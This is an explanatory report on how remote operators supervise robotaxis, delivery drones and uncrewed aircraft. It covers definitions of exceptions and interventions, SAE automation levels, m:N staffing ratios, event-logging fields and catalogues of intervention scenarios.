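# When Human Operators Must Step In: Classifying Exceptions and Interventions in Automated Vehicles and Aircraft

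## What it means to supervise automated vehicles and aircraft

Robotaxis, driverless trucks, delivery robots and many drones travel with no driver or pilot on board. Software handles ordinary trips, and a person called the operator, usually in a remote control room, deals with what the software cannot resolve alone. The company is the firm that runs the vehicles. An exception is an event that the automation does not resolve and that may need a person. An intervention is an action the operator takes in response to an exception that changes what the vehicle does or allows it to continue. The number of vehicles one operator can supervise depends largely on how often exceptions occur and how long each one occupies the operator.

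Two hypothetical but ordinary cases show the sequence. In the first, a robotaxi with a passenger reaches a junction where a broken-down lorry and a row of cones block its lane. The car's sensors detect the obstruction, but its software finds no path that it rates as safe and lawful, so the car stops and sends a request, with camera images, to a remote centre. An operator who has not been watching this car opens the request and must first work out where the car is, what the cones mean and whether the lorry is about to move. The operator replies that the lane is closed and suggests a side street. The software checks the suggestion against the car's sensor data, plans a route and drives off.

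Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described much the same routine in *Advice, not control* (2026). Its remote staff answer requests from the cars' software, which can use or reject the answers, but they do not monitor the cars continuously. This is remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

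In the second case, a delivery drone arrives over a customer's garden, where a child and a dog are playing on the landing spot. The drone's camera detects movement, and the software stops the descent and holds the drone at a safe height. The operator receives an alert with an image and an estimate of how long the drone can wait as its battery drains. The operator allows the landing if the garden clears, and otherwise picks another spot or sends the drone home with the parcel. If the operator is busy with another aircraft, the software must start the flight home by itself while the drone still has enough charge to get there. The exception ends only when the drone is safely on the ground or back on a normal flight.

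### Who closes the control loop

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, a concept that the American engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to develop. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) takes its definition from Sheridan. People set subgoals for a computer from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer "itself closes an inner control loop" through actuators and sensors.

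A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. Cruise control, for example, measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose, adjusts the engine and measures again, many times a second. In the robotaxi, software runs loops like this for steering, braking and keeping its distance from other traffic. The operator works in a slower, outer loop, setting subgoals such as "take the side street" and leaving the steering to the software.

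The split matters because communication between car and operator is delayed. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for remote staff at its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 250 milliseconds each way, sending an image to the operator and a command back takes about half a second, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres. That delay would seriously handicap a remote driver, but it hardly matters to someone advising a stationary car on which street to take. An operator who is not needed for the inner loop can also, in principle, serve several vehicles.

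What the operator must do between subgoals is less clear. Chancey and Politowicz, who study human factors at NASA, cite research describing an awkward arrangement in which the software has the authority to act, but the person monitoring it remains responsible. Waymo keeps staff on call rather than having them monitor the vehicles. Aviation regulators lean toward monitoring. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that a panel from five aviation authorities discussed this at a July 2025 meeting. The panel said that a pilot who may have to take over needs to monitor the flight, keep a good picture of the situation and be ready to act. With more automation, they added, the pilot also needs regular tasks to maintain that picture. These demands limit how many aircraft one person can supervise.

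### Who must respond when automated driving fails

Most of the vocabulary for road vehicles comes from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an engineers' association. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what appears on it. The task does not include choosing the destination. The 2021 edition defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software "collectively capable of performing the entire" task on a sustained basis. The system may be able to do so only within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its developers built it. A robotaxi's domain might be limited to the mapped streets of one city and include rain but not snow.

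SAE's J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. For this report, the levels are useful as a guide to who must respond when something goes wrong. The latest revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), includes new short descriptions that make this clearer, though SAE cautions that they are not the formal definitions. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver supervises continually and steps in when needed. At Level 3, the system drives under defined conditions, but a human must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. At Level 4, the system also drives under defined conditions, but human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". Level 5 extends this to any conditions in which a human could drive.

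For remote supervision, the important distinction is between Levels 3 and 4. In the Level 3 sequence in SAE's 2021 edition of J3016, a person who is ready to take over does so when a system fails or the car leaves its operational design domain. If that person does not respond, the vehicle does something cruder, such as stopping in its lane. In the Level 4 sequence, the system itself brings the car to a minimal risk condition, even after a complete power failure. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), following J3016, defines this as a condition to which a user or the system may bring the vehicle to make a crash less likely when the trip cannot or should not continue. It is usually a stop, preferably out of the way of traffic.

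The roles in J3016 are expected roles, so a level specifies who should respond but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. SAE notes, for example, that a driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 system is on still has the role of driver.

The levels were never meant to cover the robotaxi at the blocked junction. It is stationary with nothing broken, and no human needs to drive it to keep the risk down, but it cannot finish its trip. A Level 4 vehicle can therefore depend on human help even though it needs no human driver. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) puts Waymo's cars in this class. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) describes "a small army of human overseers" behind the robotaxis and self-driving trucks now appearing on American roads. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned the companies and found that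 what these people do differs from firm to firm.

Stopping can also cause problems, though the word "minimal" may suggest otherwise. A car stopped in a junction holds up buses and perhaps a fire engine, and on a fast road other drivers may run into it. An operator who gets it moving again may therefore reduce risk as well as delay.

### Why aircraft are harder to leave alone

Aviation has no accepted set of automation levels like SAE's. Aptima's summary of the 2025 meeting describes a proposed standard from ASTM, another standards body, whose drafters chose a flexible framework for analysing each system rather than a fixed set of levels. Aviation starts instead from the pilot in command, or the remote pilot in command when nobody is on board the aircraft.

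The pilot's title suggests more hands-on control than the job may involve. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, a NASA white paper (Lacher, 2025), uses it for the human with command-and-control authority over the flight. Depending on the design, this person may have no access to the inner loop and may influence the flight path only through high-level guidance. The paper assumes that the pilot needs qualifications that fit the duties, but not necessarily today's licence or training. Lacher argued at the 2025 meeting that software may come to hold more authority and responsibility, but that only a human or a human organisation can be accountable for what happens.

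Commercial drone delivery depends on flight beyond visual line of sight, where the remote pilot can see neither the drone nor whatever might hit it. Pilots of crewed aircraft look out of the window for other traffic and steer clear of it, which the rules call "see and avoid". Uncrewed aircraft need a substitute, known as detect-and-avoid. Sensors, or receivers that pick up other aircraft's position broadcasts, find the traffic, and then either software or the remote pilot moves the drone out of the way. In an Oregon State University study of operations by the drone delivery company Wing, which Aptima also summarises, the pilots in command carried out the detect-and-avoid tasks themselves. Whether an approaching helicopter is an exception that needs a person, or a routine event that software handles, can therefore depend on the operation.

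Supervising an aircraft remotely depends on a radio or satellite link that carries commands up and information down. When the link drops, the operator can no longer intervene, and the aircraft has to follow a procedure chosen beforehand, such as continuing on its route, circling, returning or landing. The operator still has to do things such as tell air traffic control what the aircraft will probably do next. In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff presented 25 scenarios for large uncrewed cargo aircraft to pilots, air traffic controllers and a dispatcher. In six of them, the link failed, including during a weather detour, in a holding pattern, on the descent to landing and at other difficult points in the flight.

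Much of this stems from a physical difference between the two kinds of vehicle. A car that has braked to a halt can stay there without further control, but an aeroplane needs forward speed to stay up. A multirotor drone can hover, but hovering drains its battery. A holding pattern gives more time but uses fuel. The only lasting equivalent of the car's stop is a landing, which requires a suitable place to land, and the landing place was the original problem for the drone over the garden.

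An aircraft can't stop in flight to wait for help, so its operator has limited time to respond. If three robotaxis stop and need help at the same time, two of them have to wait, which usually results in irritated passengers and a traffic jam. Wolter and Davikoff describe one pilot supervising three aircraft in the air: one beginning its arrival at a major airport, one 50 nautical miles from a small municipal field, and one just departing. When a storm cell develops in front of one of them, the pilot has to work out a detour and get it approved by air traffic control while monitoring the other two. If that is too much, the pilot can hand an aircraft to a colleague, but the colleague then needs time to understand the flight. A car on a motorway must also get safely from full speed to a standstill, but once it has stopped, its operator has time to think.

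### Operators, vehicles and the m:N notation

The usual shorthand for these arrangements is m:N, read "m to N", where m is the number of operators and N is the number of vehicles they supervise. Wolter and Davikoff showed their participants layouts of 1:2, 1:5 and 2:5. In the 2:5 layout, two people share five aircraft and can pass them back and forth when one person is overloaded. Lacher's white paper defines m:N operations as those in which one or more remote pilots, or people in an equivalent role, supervise at least two airborne aircraft at once and are responsible and accountable for them. Under this definition, the automation also has the authority to perform much of the flight, including making safety decisions.

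Moving a pilot from the cockpit to a desk saves no labour if every aircraft still needs its own pilot. Lacher says the industry is seeking approval for m:N operations to lower operating costs and make growth possible. In *Removing Barriers for Safe Multi-Vehicle Operations* (2023), Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, called the capability essential to "scaling quickly and affordably". Wolter and Davikoff also cite a shortage of pilots at a time of rising demand for air cargo.

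A ratio of staff to vehicles can mislead. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per person. But nobody was watching 43 cars, the 70 included the Event Response Team, and the 3,000 cars were not necessarily all on the road at once. Similarly, a Eurocontrol official told the 2025 meeting about a show in which two pilots flew 600 drones, a ratio of 1:300, but the crew also included four observers and a project manager. Whether those five count toward m depends on what the ratio is used for.

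Operators have work to do even when no exceptions occur. Most uncrewed aircraft, apart from small ones at very low altitude, fly under instrument rules that require the pilot to talk to air traffic control by voice and follow its instructions promptly. Lacher's white paper raises the possibility that one pilot might speak to several controllers on different frequencies and mix up the aircraft or the instructions.

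### How a NASA working group came to study exceptions

In the United States, much of the thinking on these questions has taken place in a working group convened by NASA, with members from government, industry and universities. The group aims to identify and reduce the barriers to m:N operations. It first divided its work by type of aircraft. When it met in November 2022, it had subgroups for small drones, large uncrewed aircraft, high-altitude platforms and urban air mobility, which mostly means air taxis (Sadler and Scheff, 2022, *m:N Working Group*).

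By March 2024 the organisers had changed the plan. *m:N Working Group* (Scheff and Sadler, 2024) reports that the subgroups for large aircraft and high-altitude platforms had disbanded, while the one for small drones carried on independently. The main effort now went into how to evaluate m:N operations, how to fit them into the airspace, and interventions and exceptions. Andy Thurling of the drone company DroneUp led the subgroup on interventions and exceptions, and each subgroup was to produce a white paper. The change makes sense because parcel drones and cargo planes, though very different machines, can both lose a link or run into bad weather, and somebody then has to work out how much of a person's attention the event will take.

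By July 2025 Thurling's subgroup was discussing an m:E:N ratio, in which E stands for exceptions, and had drafted a taxonomy of exceptions. The parent group has since become the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group. Samantha Emerson of Aptima, the research company that runs the group's meetings for NASA, said in Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2026) that the right ratio had proved "more complex than simply the number of unmanned aircraft". It also depends on the surrounding traffic, the size of the area the operator monitors and the operator's role. The interventions and exceptions subgroup is now developing simulations that a company could run thousands of times before applying to the Federal Aviation Administration for certification. The company would use them to find out when its operators would have to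 step in and where that leads to safety problems.

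## Deciding what counts as an exception and as an intervention

A simulation of how often operators step in needs counts from real operations, and those counts depend on what the analyst treats as one event. For example, the operator helping the robotaxi stuck behind the broken-down lorry might send three messages, one saying the lane is closed, one suggesting the side street, and one confirming the route. A log of exceptions would show one event, and a log of messages would show three. A log of disengagements would show none, because the software drove the car throughout. All three logs would be accurate, but a company that compared its three messages with a competitor's one exception couldn't tell whose cars need more help.

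What counts as an intervention can also determine who may do the work. In France, only an authorised person with a driving licence for that class of vehicle may carry out a "remote intervention". The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) therefore goes through a control centre's tasks one by one to identify which fall under the term.

### Five events that need separate names

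An exception may need a person, but it can occur without anyone reacting. In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over an automated car that was driving at night without headlights. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collected this and other incidents from news reports and public records. If nobody at the company had noticed, there was an exception but no intervention until the police arrived, because no one had asked for help or given any.

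A request for help is a message that the software or a passenger sends to get an operator's attention. If a vehicle's safety depends partly on a remote operator, EU rules require that the people on board have a way to call one. A passenger who calls to ask how long the trip will take has made a request, even though nothing is wrong with the drive.

For counting purposes, an intervention is any action by a person that changes what an automated vehicle does or allows it to continue, whether or not there is an exception. Operators sometimes step in when nothing is wrong, as when one sees a car slow down behind a cyclist and tells it to change lanes when it was about to do so anyway. Purely commercial decisions are best logged separately, as dispatching. The French Ministry also leaves them out, and gives the example of skipping a stop for reasons unrelated to safety.

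A disengagement is the switching off of automated driving during operation, by the system or by a person. Imagine a shuttle whose software switches off automated driving for a routine self-check while passengers board at the terminus, then switches it on again. That is a disengagement with no exception and no human action. (California has its own definition for company reports, which matters when comparing published counts.)

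A vehicle can also enter a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, without needing human help. Suppose heavy rain takes a car outside its operational design domain. The car pulls into a lay-by, waits ten minutes and drives on when the rain eases, all as its developers intended. EU rules allow this, provided that the car's self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. The stop was therefore not an exception, though it would have become one if the car had been unable to restart.

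### Whether help was needed and whether anyone asked

Requests are easy to count because the software logs them, but the count partly reflects developers' choices. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group whose definitions the French Ministry reproduces, uses the word "trigger" for whatever prompts a vehicle to seek human support, and notes that developers set these thresholds in advance. If a developer lowers a threshold, requests go up even on the same roads. The ministry also discusses letting people in the control centre make the alerts more or less selective, for example according to how busy the operator is. A shift with few alerts may then reflect only a more selective setting.

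Whether help was needed is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without a person. A workable rule is that help was needed if the vehicle would otherwise have hurt someone, broken a traffic law or failed to continue within a time limit the company set in advance. If a blockage clears by itself after four minutes, help was needed under a two-minute limit but not under a five-minute one.

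| | Someone asked for help | Nobody asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help was needed** | A lorry blocks the lane for an hour. The car finds no lawful path and sends a request. | A power line lies across the road. The software does not recognise it and the car drives on. |
| **Help was not needed** | A van blocks the lane. The car sends a request, and the van leaves 20 seconds later. | A car waits behind a bus. An operator tells it to overtake just as it is about to pull out. |

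Everyone designing a control centre has the lorry case in mind. The van case interrupts the operator and may take some attention, so it belongs in the workload figures even though the car would have managed alone. Nearly everything in the bottom right-hand cell is ordinary driving, which event logs don't record. The rest is needless interventions like the one behind the bus.

The power line is the most troublesome case. The software requests help only when it detects a problem, and here it detects a clear road. Its confidence stays above the threshold for a request, so the request log for that evening is empty. Tandon and colleagues list a real example from a 2024 hearing covered by the news site CalMatters, at which driverless cars were said to have driven "through emergency scenes and into downed wires". Another car "drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop". Their collection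 comes from public reports, so it is evidence that such events happen but not of how often. It also doesn't record whether each car sent a request, so treating these two cases as unrequested is an inference from what the cars did.

The obvious remedy is to have operators look for trouble themselves. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, call help reactive when the vehicle requests it and proactive when an operator notices the need while monitoring. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites a recommendation to prefer reactive help. This saves labour but offers no protection against a fault that the vehicle can't detect. Waymo's remote staff do not watch the cars continuously, so they would usually have to hear about the power line from somebody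 else.

To find cases in which a car needed help but no one requested it, companies can check calls from passengers and police, complaints from the city, sudden braking, and recordings of trips without requests. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours in a month. Reviewers watch a random 500 hours without requests and find two such cases. At that rate, there would be about 40 in the month, none of them in the request log. But with only two cases found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 145, so a company has to review a lot of video to get a useful estimate.

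In a simpler variant, a drone that has lost its radio link may need help but cannot ask for it. The ground station can still raise an alarm when the drone's regular signals stop arriving. The log should record that alarm as detection by the ground station, since the drone made no request.

People other than operators sometimes intervene. Tandon and colleagues report that after a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it out of the way by hand. That was an intervention because a person changed what the vehicle did, but a log that covers only the control centre would not include it.

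### The handover timeline, in the car and at a distance

Research on cars with a driver on board offers a way to describe how a person becomes involved. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* (McCall, McGee and colleagues, 2019) divides handovers into scheduled, non-emergency and emergency, and separates those the system begins from those the driver begins. The vocabulary is not settled, and FAME's European glossary entry *Takeover* (2025) treats "handover" and "takeover" as synonyms for transfers in both directions. In this report, a handover passes driving from the software to a person, and a handback returns it.

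A car that can drive itself only on motorways has a scheduled handover at its exit, which the software can plan for many kilometres ahead. The system may begin a non-emergency handover if the lane markings start to fade on a quiet, straight road, and a driver can begin one because they feel like driving. In an emergency, the system may hand over because a sensor has failed in a bend, or the driver may grab the wheel because a child has run out and the car hasn't reacted.

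*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) also classifies changes of control by whether they were required. Taking the wheel to avoid a crash is mandatory, while taking it for pleasure is optional. The scheme describes what the driver and the automation actually do, which is what an event log needs to record, whereas SAE's levels set out what each is supposed to do.

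McCall and colleagues follow each handover through a first alert, the handover itself and the return to automated control, asking at each stage what the system and the driver are responsible for. Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both* (2017), divide the process into smaller steps. The system prepares the transition and issues a signal. The driver perceives the signal, puts down a phone or food, and reaches what the paper calls sufficient control, the physical ability to steer and brake. The driver has full control only after also understanding the traffic situation. To return to automated control, someone switches the automation on, the software takes over the driving and the driver goes back to the other activity.

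Any published handover time depends on whether it measures the return to sufficient control or to full control. Many studies measure only up to the driver's first physical response, such as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 5 per cent. Few include the time the driver needs to understand the situation again. Wintersberger and colleagues surveyed reported times and found that they ranged from a little over one second to several seconds. They also point out that studies often give only the minimum or the average, although safety depends on the slowest drivers.

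The early stages of a response take longer when the operator is remote. Unlike a driver in the car, a remote operator may be busy with another vehicle when the alert arrives, in which case the request has to wait. The operator then has to work out the scene from camera images, without feeling the car's movements or hearing much of the street. Sufficient control means little at this point, because a remote operator can click a button within a second of opening a request without understanding the scene, such as why there are cones in the road.

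In remote assistance, nobody hands over the driving, so the stages become request, opening, understanding, answer, the software's check of that answer, and the resumption of the trip. Only remote driving involves a true handover. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) reconstructs that process from interviews with experts. The operator assesses the situation, takes over, drives past the obstacle, brings the vehicle to a safe state and requests self-driving. The vehicle takes back the driving only after checking that it is confident enough to resume. If the automatic transition fails, the operator tries to stop the vehicle and hands over manually.

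The operator's distance from the vehicle changes the emergency category most. A system can't responsibly hand control of a car in a bend to a remote operator who may be talking to a passenger in another car. EU rules therefore require a fully automated vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain, and to warn the remote operator if there is one. The software deals with the danger before the operator has to deal with the stopped car. For this reason, the French Ministry distinguishes help given while the vehicle is moving from help given after it stops.

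The ministry's document also describes draft rules for urban shuttles that would let passengers start the process by pressing a safety stop button. Away from a station, the shuttle must then stop as soon as it can do so with minimal risk, and within 30 seconds at most, unless the operator cancels the request first. If the operator does not respond, the moving shuttle stops, whereas the robotaxi at the junction would remain stationary.

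### Hard cases

When an operator merely confirms what the vehicle was about to do, the best test of whether this is an intervention is also what would happen if nobody answered. If the vehicle was waiting for permission, the confirmation allowed it to continue and counts as an intervention, however trivial. If the vehicle would have gone ahead anyway, the log should show a response but no intervention. French law makes no such distinction. It counts any acknowledgement of a manoeuvre that the system proposes as an intervention, although the system stays responsible for carrying it out, so a company operating in France would have to keep a count under each definition.

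Watching without acting is not an intervention. If a drone operator opens an alert, sees the child and the dog going indoors, and leaves the drone to land by itself, the operator has not intervened, but the 40 seconds spent on the alert should count as handling time. Neither Shi and colleagues nor the French Ministry treats monitoring as a separate form of help. Shi and colleagues do require it in one situation, when an operator's advice sends a vehicle outside its operational design domain, where its software would not have gone alone. The operator must then keep watching, because the vehicle may no longer avoid collisions reliably, and the intervention lasts until the vehicle is back within its limits.

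Moving a camera is harder to classify because zooming or turning a camera that the driving software also uses changes the software's view of the road. The French Ministry suggests allowing this only while the vehicle is stationary. Giving the operator a separate camera avoids the problem.

When one event takes three messages, the log should show one exception and one intervention, with the number of messages as a detail. Suppose the lorry at the junction occupies the operator for 75 seconds. Ten such events make ten interventions of 75 seconds or, counted by message, thirty of 25 seconds. The total time is the same, but counting by message wrongly suggests that the operator could have helped another car between messages, when they were waiting for the car's reply and keeping the whole junction in mind. The event ends when the vehicle is back in normal operation. If it stops at the same cones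 five minutes later, the log should record a new exception, because an operator has to work out the scene again, and link it to the earlier one.

When the van leaves before the operator answers, the event is an exception without an intervention. The software had not resolved the situation when it sent its request, and a person might have been needed. Leaving such events out would also distort comparisons between teams. A team that answers within 10 seconds will help the car round the van and log an intervention, while a team that takes 30 seconds will find the van gone and log nothing. Counting only interventions would therefore make the slower team's cars look better.

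An intervention that proves unnecessary still counts as an intervention, but is recorded with a note that it was not needed. It used the operator's time and may have created a risk, and a rising number of such interventions may mean that operators don't trust the software or can't tell what it is about to do. An operator who stops a car because a child is standing at the kerb has acted sensibly, even if a replay later shows that the car would have stopped by itself. If companies treat every such case as an error, operators will learn to hesitate before intervening.

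### What an event record needs

Most of these decisions are easier to apply and revise if the company stores the facts of each event and assigns categories afterwards. The table lists a minimum set of fields, filled in with invented details for the robotaxi at the junction.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When normal operation stopped coping, even if someone established this only later | 14:02:10, car stops behind lorry |
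| Detection | Who or what noticed first | The car's software |
| Request | Time and sender, or "none" | 14:02:25, software |
| Opening | When an operator began to look | 14:02:50 |
| First response | When the operator first sent something to the vehicle | 14:03:20, "lane closed" |
| Actions | Every message or command, and who sent it | Three messages, one operator |
| Vehicle's reaction | Whether the software accepted, changed or rejected each one | Accepted all three |
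| Driving state | Any disengagement or minimal risk condition, with times | No disengagement; stationary until 14:03:40 |
| Resolution | When normal operation resumed, and how | 14:04:05, on side street |
| Operator time | From opening to release, for each operator | 75 seconds |
| Actual outcome | Harm, rule-breaking, delay, obstruction | 90-second stop, no harm |
| Counterfactual outcome | What would probably have happened without a person, and how anyone knows | Stuck until 14:51, when another car's camera shows the lorry leaving |

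The times measure different things. The car stood still for 90 seconds, which is the delay the passenger and the traffic behind noticed. The request waited 25 seconds for an operator, which reflects staffing. The operator needed another 30 seconds to understand the scene before responding, and a record with a single "response time" would combine this with the wait. Operator time needs an entry for each person because a colleague may take over. Aptima describes a NASA plan in which operators pass an "unhealthy" aircraft between them so that one person can concentrate on it, which means one exception takes time from two people.

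EU rules already cover part of the table. They require a fully automated vehicle's event data recorder to store the system's requests to a remote operator and the operator's own requests and inputs. Those entries can't show a need that nobody reported, or whether the advice was good.

The quality of the advice matters because the companies rely on the vehicle to filter out mistakes. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned in 2026 said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the office notes that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. If a record shows only that an operator answered and the car moved on, a reviewer can't tell a good answer from a bad one that the car obeyed. Storing the advice, the software's reaction and the outcome together makes this possible.

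The counterfactual outcome is the hardest field to fill in honestly. If the operator acted when a car was about to overtake a bus, the company can save the path the software had planned at that moment, then replay the scene in a simulator without the operator's input. That works for the next few seconds, but the longer the replay runs, the more it depends on guesses about what other road users would have done. For a blocked lane, later camera images may show what would have happened. In other cases a reviewer has to make a judgement, preferably before learning how the event ended, and should be free to enter "unknown".

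## Sorting exceptions by cause and by demand on the operator

An analyst with a record like the one for the robotaxi at the junction can sort the event by its cause and by its demand on the operator. The cause is why the automation stopped coping. Here, a lorry and some cones blocked the lane, and the software found no lawful path. The demand is what a person had to do, which was to understand the scene from camera images and choose another street within a couple of minutes. Engineers need the causes to see what to fix, while whoever staffs the control centre needs the demands to plan for operators' workload. If a lorry and a burst water main each take an operator 75 seconds, the planner can treat them alike.

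Exceptions with the same cause can place different demands on the operator. A flat tyre disables a robotaxi in a car park or a motorway lane, but on the motorway someone has to act before another vehicle hits it.

### Two catalogues of trouble on the road

Most published lists of causes come from interviews. Tener and Lanir (2024), in *Investigating intervention road scenarios for teleoperation of autonomous vehicles*, interviewed 14 experts in the remote operation of automated vehicles. The interviews were semi-structured, with topics prepared in advance but room for the conversation to develop. The researchers then used thematic analysis, labelling passages in the transcripts and grouping the labels into themes. Their catalogue lists situations in which a car may need help from a remote operator, and is intended for people who design operators' screens and controls.

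Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, drew instead on people experienced with conventional traffic. The team, mostly from Coventry University, studied the National Exhibition Centre (NEC) near Birmingham, a large events site with private roads and a planned automated shuttle. They interviewed 13 local safety experts from four departments: traffic safety, bus driving, event management, and safety and marshalling. Each had three to nine years of relevant experience.

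The interviews took place in two group sessions of about an hour. The researchers first explained the shuttle's route and described problems automated vehicles had met elsewhere. Participants then recounted incidents, wrote them on sticky notes and placed the notes on a map. One participant wrote "Stag on road", which the team combined with the spoken account and the location to create a scenario in which a stag dashes out of the woods onto a straight two-way road with a 15 mph limit. The team produced 105 of these functional scenarios, which are plain-language descriptions without exact speeds or distances.

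Medojevic and colleagues sorted the scenarios by four sources of disturbance. They identified eight kinds of animal, from squirrels to an unattended horse; 22 kinds of object, including carpet rolls and delivery boxes left in the road; and 16 kinds of traffic participant, such as a forklift driving against the flow. The fourth source, which they call local control, covers two kinds of actor, the venue's control centre and its staff.

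Earlier catalogues had no category for local control. The NEC changes its road layout to suit each event, reverses traffic flows and closes routes. When congestion is bad, staff send vehicles through the car parks to make room for a longer queue. All transport can be suspended when a member of the royal family arrives at the neighbouring airport. Because the control centre cannot communicate directly with the vehicles, the software or a remote operator has to work out the new arrangements from temporary signs and hand signals.

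The Haifa researchers collected situations that may call for remote help, whereas the Coventry team started from disturbances on the road, whether or not a particular vehicle would need help with them. The Coventry team interviewed venue staff because people in remote centres mostly know the routes, hours and weather in which their vehicles already run. Venue staff also know about dangers they have already dealt with. If a marshal always closes a risky crossing before a concert, the accident records show no crashes there, but a shuttle that fails to stop for the marshal could still hit someone.

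The venue staff also overlook some causes. None of the four sources of disturbance is a fault in the vehicle, such as a failed sensor or a lost connection. The interviewers asked about weather, but it has no category either, and in one scenario it appears only as the wind that drags a barrier down the road. Specialists in remote operation can better describe technical failures, so a company drawing up its own list should talk to both groups. Medojevic and colleagues also cite earlier German work that combined vehicle, environment and operator factors, and a later catalogue of 74 cases from control-room observations, interviews and trials.

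### What the vehicle finds hard

A disturbance only partly explains why a vehicle stops, since a box in the road stops some vehicles and not others. The Coventry team therefore also classified each scenario by what the automation would have to do: perception (detecting and recognising something), manoeuvre (moving safely around it), or decision (choosing a route or working out which rules apply).

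| Challenge to the vehicle | Scenarios | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 7 | Traffic participants, objects |
| Manoeuvre only | 4 | Traffic participants |
| Decision only | 7 | Local control |
| Perception and manoeuvre | 42 | Objects, traffic participants |
| Perception and decision | 15 | Local control, traffic participants |
| Manoeuvre and decision | 2 | Traffic participants, objects |
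| All three | 28 | Traffic participants |

Perception is a challenge in 92 of the 105 scenarios, and 87 combine at least two challenges. The carpet roll is typical, because the shuttle has to see it and then get around it. The forklift on the wrong side of the road involves all three challenges, since the shuttle must also decide which lane to use.

Medojevic and colleagues measure a scenario's complexity by the number of challenges it contains, from Level 1 for one challenge to Level 3 for all three. These levels are unrelated to SAE's. They expect more complex scenarios to demand more of the operator. They also link their categories to Jens Rasmussen's framework, which distinguishes practised skills, the use of known rules, and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Manoeuvres correspond to skills, and difficult decisions to reasoning.

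That link between the vehicle's difficulty and the operator's is plausible but untested, and some cases go against it. If a large sheet of plastic blows across the road, the software faces two challenges because it can't determine whether the sheet is solid or find a way around it, but an operator sees at a glance what it is. An order to suspend all services may require only one decision from each shuttle, but the operator may then have to find somewhere for every shuttle on the site to stop, talk to the passengers and learn from the venue when service can resume. A planner who used the complexity levels to predict the operator's workload would overestimate it in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

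The challenges also reflect the researchers' judgement of what might cause problems for a vehicle. No shuttle drove through the 105 scenarios, so each is only a possible exception, and some will turn out to be ordinary driving.

### Why the catalogues can't show frequency

The table counts each scenario once, whether it happens every week or has happened once in nine years, so its 40 per cent figure for perception and manoeuvre does not predict their share of a shuttle's requests for help. Suppose delivery boxes block the shuttle twice a week and take an operator two minutes each time, while a royal visit happens once a year and takes four hours. Each is a single entry in the catalogue, but the boxes cause 104 exceptions a year and take about three and a half hours in total, while the visit causes one exception.

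The totals also depend on how finely the researchers divide the scenarios. If carpet rolls, boxes and road signs were one entry called "object in lane", the share of perception and manoeuvre scenarios would fall. Memory also affects the totals, because people remember rare events, such as meeting a stag, better than common ones, such as passing a badly parked van. The opening presentation on known problems may also have steered participants towards similar stories.

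Medojevic and colleagues acknowledge that single sessions could miss seasonal events and that they did not formally check whether further interviews would turn up new scenarios. Larger samples would make a catalogue more complete but wouldn't produce rates. Interviewees can be asked how often boxes fall off lorries, but they can't recall how often a shuttle failed to get past the boxes if it has yet to run. To calculate that rate, a company needs logged events and the hours or distance over which they occurred.

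Interviews are better at showing that an exception can happen at all. A test team that had never heard of traffic being diverted through car parks would probably not think to simulate it, and months of driving on quiet days would not reveal it.

### Six causes in the air

The list of causes is shorter for aircraft, and fewer of them are visible from outside. The table covers six that an operator of remotely supervised aircraft has to plan for. What the aircraft can do without the operator depends on its equipment.

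| Cause | What the aircraft may do alone | What may be left to a person | What limits the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Follow a procedure chosen beforehand | Warn controllers or other operators | Fuel or charge, and traffic along the route |
| Conflicting traffic | Move out of the way | Choose the avoiding move, if the software doesn't | The speed at which the aircraft are closing |
| Weather | Hold, divert or turn back | Choose a detour and get it approved | Distance to the storm |
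| Low energy | Head for home or the nearest landing site | Choose between finishing, returning and landing early | Remaining charge or fuel |
| Failed equipment | Switch to a backup | Judge whether the flight can go on | How long the backup lasts |
| Unavailable landing site | Hover, circle or go home | Find or approve another site | Charge or fuel beyond what the return needs |

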